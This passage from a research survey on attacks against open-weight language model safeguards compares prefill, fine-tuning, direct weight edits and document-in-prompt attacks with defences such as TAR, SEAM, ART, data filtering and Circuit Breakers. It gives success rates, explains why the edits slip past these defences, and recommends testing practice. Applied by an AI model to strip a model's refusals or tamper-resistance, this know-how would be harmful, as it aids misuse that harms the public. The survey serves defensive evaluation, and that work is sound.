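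The results for TAR are much less certain because they differ between the paper's tables. In the main results, the edit succeeds on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests. A later table, whose caption describes the same full search, gives 68% and 77%. On HarmBench, 33% would be barely above the 29% for plain requests, while 77% would mean the defence had failed. In another experiment with a different judge, the edit succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% in the main results. TAR's lead over SEAM also depends on the test. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAR resisted the edit better than SEAM on all three sets when the attacker could try all 96 versions. But a single version chosen in advance succeeded on 40% of HarmBench requests against TAR and only 8% against SEAM. On a small Qwen model, the full search also succeeded more often against TAR (26%) than against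 SEAM (16%).

#### Why the edit gets past them

SEAM's protection depends on the direction in which the weights move. Let $\delta$ be any small change to the weights $\theta$, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on ordinary tasks. Then

$$L_b(\theta+\delta)\approx L_b(\theta)+\langle g_b,\delta\rangle$$

SEAM trains the model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning makes the last term positive, which means the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. The direct edit instead changes the weights in a direction calculated from the model's activations, and SEAM's training does nothing to make the last term positive for that change. A prefill does not change the weights, so $\delta$ is zero and a defence that responds to weight changes is not triggered.

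TAR has a similar gap because its simulated attacks don't include the edit. Some protection may still carry over. Kuo and colleagues suggest this happens because TAR keeps the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart, but their evidence, a visual comparison of activations, is only suggestive.

Both defences leave the underlying knowledge in the model. The edit contains no chemistry or computer code, so any harmful detail in the answers must have come from what the model already knew. An attacker who fine-tunes such a model mostly removes its refusals, and there are other ways to do that. However, the judge didn't check whether the answers were correct. Kuo and colleagues tested only the form of TAR that protects refusals, so their results don't cover the version that tries to suppress knowledge of biological weapons.

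#### The fixed opening

The fixed opening raised SEAM's rate on Llama 3.1 8B by only four to nine percentage points. This is weak evidence that SEAM resists prefill. In FAR.AI's study of 50 open models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded far less often than the best openings, so even a vulnerable model would probably show a low rate for one simple phrase.

The effect was also larger on smaller models. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, the same opening raised the success rate from 1% to 34%. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the edit succeeded on 41% of requests by itself and on 80% when Kuo and colleagues added the opening. An attacker with the weights can combine these methods with almost no extra effort.

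#### A partial repair

Kuo and colleagues then developed ART, a training method that repeatedly applies the edit to the model and adjusts the original weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing harmful answers. On Gemma 3 1B, ART alone reduced the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. It reduced the rate from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, compared with none before.

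A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, measured both kinds of attack on the same defences:

| Defence | Fine-tuning succeeds | Direct edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against the edit but not against fine-tuning. TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points, but that of the edit by only 16. Each method mainly protected against the attack its designers had simulated, as one would expect if the training protects against particular attacks but leaves the knowledge in place. Combining TAR and ART gave some protection against both attacks, but an attacker would still succeed on two requests in three.

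SEAM did surprisingly badly against fine-tuning in Kuo and colleagues' tests, given how well it did in its designers' own. Kuo and colleagues retrained SEAM on different data and attacked it with a mixture of 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples. They also measured only how often the model gave harmful answers. SEAM allows harmful training but is supposed to make the resulting model useless, so a high rate of harmful answers doesn't prove that the attacker got a capable model.

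### Models that never learned the material

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

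The filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger version removed all of these, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker version was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

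O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public questions about virology, genetics and related subjects, as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice test right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a second format in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing in that format. Their general knowledge was no worse than the unfiltered model's.

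#### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of that material than the unfiltered one. The researchers also compared them with models protected by Circuit Breakers, which here trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes the dangerous material. Fine-tuning quickly removed that protection, even when the data was ordinary encyclopedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

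Missing knowledge is hard to restore by fine-tuning because the attacker has to supply the facts, and may want the model to answer thousands of different factual questions. Undoing a refusal only requires changing how the model responds to a class of requests, and a few examples may be enough.

The designers of the defence also chose the attacks, which weakens this result as it does other impressive step counts. All four fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate, and varying it is one of the first things an attacker would try. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably do better. Perturbing the models' activations was already surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not in the other format.

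Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method blanked out individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore a model's medical performance to that of an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method.

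But filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size, comparison method and measure of success, so they don't directly conflict. Still, the tenfold advantage may not carry over to every filter and subject.

#### When halving the data did nothing

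OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but had the full amount of biology data. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had no substantial effect.

Comparing two different models is a rough measure, but the result is plausible because a model can still learn a fact that appears in many documents after half of them are removed. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering noticeably less effective, at least when errors were rare to begin with. They got better results by filtering more aggressively, though this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. A developer that reports having "filtered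 the training data" has therefore said little about how well the model is protected, unless it also reports what remained.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can learn to be toxic or compliant from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem because the knowledge attackers need is closely tied to what defenders need.

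#### Putting the document in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps information out of a model's weights, but an attacker can supply that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they had learned reading comprehension from the rest of their training data and the questions then required nothing else.

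In the formula at the start of the section, $k$ depends on both the weights and the prompt. A rough way to write this is

$$k=\max\{k_\theta,\;k_x\}$$

where $k_\theta$ is the chance that the weights contain the information and $k_x$ is the chance that the prompt does. Filtering brings $k_\theta$ close to zero and has no effect on $k_x$. No amount of resistance to fine-tuning changes that, because the attacker isn't trying to restore the missing knowledge.

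Circuit Breakers disrupts a model whenever it processes dangerous biology, wherever the text came from. Models with this protection did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer, whether or not O'Brien and colleagues had also filtered their training data. Data filtering and Circuit Breakers therefore complement each other. But none of the defences, including the combination, held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts in the prompt.

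#### How much ignorance protects

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is a real obstacle to attackers who don't have that material themselves. A novice who asks a filtered model how to grow a pathogen will get a vague or wrong answer, and jailbreaks, prefills and edits that remove refusals can't supply facts the model never learned. The novice would have to find suitable documents before fine-tuning the model on them or giving them to the model to read.

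O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good training data to be the main cost of an attack. The 10,000-step attack itself was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The team that created the biology questions reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That sum includes writing the test questions, so the documents alone would cost less. But dangerous material may be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless papers used in this research.

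O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could find the documents without a language model, so a model that merely repeats them adds little. This is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less convincing when a novice can find the material and can't understand it, because a model that explains and connects several papers could then help a great deal. Their test doesn't settle this, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

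Web access further weakens the protection from filtering, because the model can find documents that the attacker wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI's earlier work found that browsing substantially improves models' scores on biology risk tests, which is why Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a browser. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples found through search, and they advise against relying on filtering alone. Filtering should therefore protect best against misuse that depends on information that is hard to find or takes years of training to apply.

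### Why the ordering still holds

A model may withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but give way when someone pastes in an abstract. Anyone who holds the weights can paste in the same abstract, so the model is no harder to attack with weight access than with text alone. This is consistent with the ordering of the three permissions, in which weight access can never be worth less than text-only access.

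The ordering concerns the best possible attack, while a test covers only the attacks that someone has tried. SEAM mostly withstood the fine-tuning attacks its designers tested. Kuo and colleagues' direct edit then succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests, although it needed no more access than the earlier attacks. Evidence that a defence resists fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that it resists people who have the weights.

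The ordering makes no claim about external filters, because a filtered service and its model running without filters are different systems.

### Defences against each surface

In the table, "held" means the defence withstood the attacks of that kind in the tests named so far, and "failed" means at least one such attack often succeeded. "Untested" means those tests didn't try that kind of attack on the defence, though other researchers may have.

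| Defence | Prompts | Prefill or repeated sampling | Fine-tuning | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| External filters | Latest Anthropic version held; earlier versions failed | Untested | Failed on a provider's service; absent from downloaded weights | Absent from downloaded weights |
| Recovery training | Failed against some computed strings | Held for openings of up to 40 tokens | Failed | Untested |
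| Circuit Breakers, for refusals | Failed against adaptive prompts | Repeated sampling held, with 13% success after 1,000 samples; prefill untested | Failed | Untested |
| TAR, for refusals | Jailbreaks without fine-tuning untested | One generic opening added little; stronger ones untested | Failed | Failed, by a disputed margin |
| SEAM | Plain requests held; jailbreaks untested | One generic opening held on Llama 8B and failed on a small Qwen model | Mostly held in its designers' tests; failed in Kuo and colleagues' test | Failed |
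| ART | Plain requests held; jailbreaks untested | One generic opening held on a small Gemma model | Failed | Failed, though less often than without it |
| Filtered training data, for biology | Held without documents; failed with them | Untested | Held for about 10,000 steps | Untested |
| Filtered data with Circuit Breakers, for biology | Held, even with documents | Untested | Failed when combined with documents | Untested |

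The fine-tuning entry for external filters refers to the monitors that Davies and colleagues added to GPT-4o. Those monitors missed most of the answers from their fine-tuned models. Testing Anthropic's filters against fine-tuning would require a different test, which none of these studies ran.

The last two rows count correct answers to biology questions, while the others mostly count harmful responses. *TamperBench* can run its attacks on models that lack dangerous knowledge as well as on models that refuse, but its published results cover only the models that refuse. The strongest entry in the fine-tuning column, for filtered training data, therefore still rests on the designers' own tests, with partial support from Rathi and Radford's smaller medical models.

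## Comparing measurements and predicting one surface from another

Correct answers to biology questions and harmful responses to forbidden requests are different outcomes, so comparing their rates can't show which of two defences is stronger. Rates that seem to count the same outcome can be just as hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. Both figures may be accurate, but the gap between them doesn't show which treatment is better. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. Both conditions are even harder to meet when the attacks use different surfaces.

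### Judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports results for eight attacks on three small open models, scored by three automatic judges. One attack translates requests into less widely spoken languages and translates the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that looks for standard refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the Qwen3 judge. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

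Readers can't simply adjust for how strict each judge is, because a judge's strictness can vary by attack. The classifier that accepted most of the translated answers gave a success rate of 0% for an attack built on fictional scenarios, while the Qwen3 judge gave 37.3%.

A judge's errors can also vary with the surface. Near-nonsense attack strings, high temperatures and heavy fine-tuning can all produce incoherent text, which some judges accept as harmful. If testers know the judge's $\text{TPR}$ and $\text{FPR}$, the shares of harmful and harmless responses that it flags, they can estimate the true success rate for one try per request as

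$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a prompt attack scores 30% and a fine-tuning attack scores 40%. The judge flags 90% of harmful responses in both cases, but it also flags 5% of the harmless responses to the prompts and 25% of those from the fine-tuned model. The true rates are about 29% and 23%, so the prompt attack was more successful. To make this correction, people have to label a sample of responses from each model and each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each.

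Testers can at least start with a judge that usually agrees with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. JADES agreed with the labels best overall, and StrongREJECT and the HarmBench judge also did consistently well. However, a judge that does well on jailbreak responses may be less reliable on the output of a model damaged by tampering.

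### The number of tries

Kuo and colleagues tested a direct weight edit and a fixed prefill on the same models with the same judge, but the edit had 96 tries per request and the prefill had one. Their results for smaller numbers of tries show how much this matters. These are the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B with the SEAM defence:

| Attack | Tries per request | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
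|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening | 1 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Direct edit, version picked at random | 1 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Direct edit, versions picked at random | 20 | 39% | 49% | 56% |
| Direct edit, every version | 96 | 73% | 96% | 93% |

With one random try, the edit did slightly worse than the opening. An attacker wouldn't pick at random, though, and a version of the edit that Kuo and colleagues chose in advance did far better than the opening on BeaverTails and AdvBench. The edit is probably the stronger attack, but by much less than the gap between 6% and 73% suggests.

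Prefill looks weak in this test, which used only one opening. But when Struppek and colleagues tried 115 openings and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked, prefill succeeded on nearly every request to most models.

The number of tries allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna, an older open model, using up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 32% using one. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

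The paper recommends plotting success against the number of tries and sending the plain request the same number of times as a baseline. Both steps require few resources and would make results from different surfaces much easier to compare.

### Effort and damage

Researchers count effort in whatever unit suits the attack. Prompt studies count queries, tampering studies count gradient steps, and UK AISI counts expert hours.

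Che and colleagues compared text and tampering attacks by counting how many times each attack ran the model forwards, to get its predictions, and backwards, to compute gradients. Their gradient-guided searches for attack strings took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes, and having another language model write the prompts took 1,920. Fine-tuning, a form of tampering, took far less computation, with between 1 and 16 forward passes and as many backward passes. But these counts leave out human work. The same table lists zero passes for a hand-written prompt, although someone had to write and revise it. Counting expert hours instead would leave out the computing.

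Dollar cost could be a common measure for attacks through prompts and attacks on weights, and FAR.AI's estimates for prompt attacks, from $58 to more than $14,000, are a start. But it leaves out the risk of getting caught, which matters to someone attacking a monitored service but hardly at all to someone working on a downloaded copy.

Attacks also damage the model to different degrees. *TamperBench* rejects any attack that lowers a model's knowledge score by more than 10%. Prompt studies seldom apply such a limit, although Anthropic found when testing its filters that heavily disguised prompts can also make the answers worse. A fine-tuning score with this limit and a prompt score without it therefore describe attackers who accept different amounts of damage.

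### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues avoided many of these problems by running 11 attacks on the same models and scoring them all on the same test. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could be relevant to weapons. They saved eight versions from each training run and added a TAR model that its developers had published, for a total of 65 models.

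Five of the attacks changed only the input text. Two were gradient-guided searches, one searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability, one used another language model, and one was a hand-written prompt. The other six were tampering attacks. Two perturbed the model's activations, one deleted the least important 15% of its weights, one fine-tuned it on encyclopedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. Each attack had to use the same string, perturbation or altered model for every question. Otherwise, an attack could have raised the score by forcing the right answer to each question without recovering any knowledge.

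To pick the best version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score. Write $A$ for a model's accuracy on the biology questions and $U$ for its average on general tests, with $A_0$ and $U_0$ for the original model. The score is

$$\frac{(A_0-A)-(U_0-U)}{A_0-0.25}$$

where 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that loses all its hazardous knowledge and nothing else gets 1. ELM, a method that trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, got 0.95, and TAR got 0.09.

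The table gives accuracy on the biology questions for the original model and four of the eight methods. The last column shows ratings for ordinary conversation on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
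| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Tampering restored almost all of the knowledge in the Circuit Breakers model, though someone who attacked it only with text would conclude that the knowledge was gone. ELM was somewhat more vulnerable to text attacks, and tampering brought it back to the level of the original model. TAR was the most resistant, but the model could hardly write fluently, so its resistance is of little practical use.

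#### One step of harmless biology

Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. That limit doesn't apply to every attack they ran, since their appendix lists some runs of 25 or 50 steps. In their shortest run, a single step on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Those passages came from biology papers in the test's non-hazardous collection and contained at most 512 tokens each, or about 33,000 in total. That is too little harmless text to have taught the model the hazardous facts, so they must still have been in the weights. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still lagged behind an unfiltered one after training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The amount of training an attacker needs is therefore a good clue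 to whether knowledge is suppressed in a model or absent from it.

#### Three components

Che and colleagues also asked how much the result of one attack reveals about the others. They arranged the increases in accuracy in a grid with one row for each of the 65 models and one column for each of the 11 attacks, which makes every model a point in an 11-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which such points are most spread out. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance in the $k$-th direction, they found that

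$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{11}}=0.89$$

If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three directions would have explained only 27% (3/11) of the variance. Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the figure of 89% probably overstates how alike the attacks are. The 65 models come from eight training runs and one published model, all based on the same original model, so many are near-copies of one another. The method also gives the most weight to attacks whose results vary most, unless researchers rescale the columns, and Che and colleagues don't describe doing so.

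The result also doesn't mean that a prompt test can replace a fine-tuning test. The largest component mainly separates the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from the other nine. Text attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), but tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with text attacks and with one another. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text gave results most like those of the text attacks that don't use gradients.

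### Using tampering to estimate the risk from prompts

A company that keeps its weights private would like to know how well an undiscovered prompt might work. Because the three permissions are ordered with $V_{\text{text}}\le V_{\text{weights}}$, knowing $V_{\text{weights}}$ would set an upper limit. But a fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on $V_{\text{weights}}$, and that bound could fall below $V_{\text{text}}$. Che and colleagues therefore had to test whether fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate, meaning one at least as high as the result of any text attack.

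The better of two types of fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best of the five text attacks the researchers had built on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder test, they used a text attack from UK AISI that the authors outside the institute couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore underestimated the text attacks for 1.5% of the models in the first test and 7.7% in the second. These percentages are rough because so many of the models are related, but the second is the better guide to how the method would do against an unknown attacker.

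Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had fine-tuned, eight to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with them. Fine-tuning attacks again beat the five text attacks on every model except the one trained to comply. But they generally didn't beat Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. This is a serious weakness, because a provider would want the estimate to cover strong attacks of this sort.

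Even if an estimate isn't a reliable upper limit, it could still help predict which models are more vulnerable. On the unlearned models, the success of activation attacks, weight deletion and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text each correlated with the success of text attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that already used text attacks raised the correlation between its predictions and the worst text result from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not help predict the average text result. The predictions carried over poorly to a different set of biology questions from UK AISI.

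On the nine refusal models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of their five text attacks. Nine models are too few to settle whether one exists, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Tampering results did correlate with those from Cascade.

An estimate that is high enough can still be too high to be informative. For the Circuit Breakers model, fine-tuning reached 0.66, while the best text attack reached 0.28. Almost every current model fails a fine-tuning test, so a provider learns little from one more failure. A pass would be strong evidence of safety, but the model that came closest, TAR, could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues compare their approach to designing buildings for several times the expected load. The comparison is apt, except that engineers can build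 structures that pass such a test, while nobody has yet shown how to build safeguards that pass one in a capable model.

All the models in both experiments derive from one 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models, or ones with reasoning and external filters, may behave differently.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

An attacker can use fine-tuning to bring out what a model already knows, and may also try to teach it something new. OpenAI tested the two separately on gpt-oss-120b, in a study that Wallace and colleagues published on August 5, 2025. It first removed the model's refusals, then trained the model in biology and in hacking.

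For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on public and in-house question sets, web browsing, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors for it to find. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, but they attribute most of the improvement to the lack of refusals and the use of a browser, which suggests that the specialised training added comparatively little. Having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer didn't help further.

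Hacking provides a cleaner test of added skill because the original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise its scores. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

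This seems to be because gpt-oss failed mostly through general weaknesses. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively as an agent, and more practice at hacking didn't fix these habits. The browser rarely helped either, since the model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%.

An attacker could also make many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but it would be risky against a live system whose owner might notice.

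OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both fields. A model crosses the biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

"Worst case" here means the worst that one skilled team achieved with mostly one method. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data, which might have helped more than rewarding better answers did. People who have the weights can keep trying newer methods, so such an estimate becomes less reliable with age.

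Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models for harm, so the comparison was probably unfavourable to gpt-oss, which makes their conclusion more credible for August 2025. But a rule that allows any release about as dangerous as the last would let the risk grow in small steps. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers should also judge the absolute risk.

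### What to test for each kind of deployment

The model card says that an open-weight release calls for tests of the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. The same principle extends to other deployments, where testers should use every control that the attacker will have:

| Deployment | Attacks to run | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Adaptive prompts, long conversations and repeated requests | Harmful answers that reach the user and, separately, how often the model complies without its filters |
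| Developer interface | The same attacks, plus every decoding control on offer, including prefill and format constraints | The same, at the settings that suit the attacker best |
| Fine-tuning service | Training files that get past the provider's screening, followed by prompts to the altered model | Harmful answers that get past the output filters, and refusals that honest customers weaken by accident |
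| Downloadable weights | Fine-tuning with a search over settings, direct edits, many prefills and combinations of these, all without filters | What the model can do once it stops refusing, including with documents, web access and training in dangerous skills |

Each row should also include the attacks from the rows above it. A company that keeps its weights private also needs the last row if theft is a realistic danger.

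Few developers can afford a study like OpenAI's. But removing a model's refusals is cheap, and it accounted for much of the improvement that Wallace and colleagues found in biology. Before publishing the weights, a small developer can therefore at least remove its model's refusals and measure what the model can do without them.
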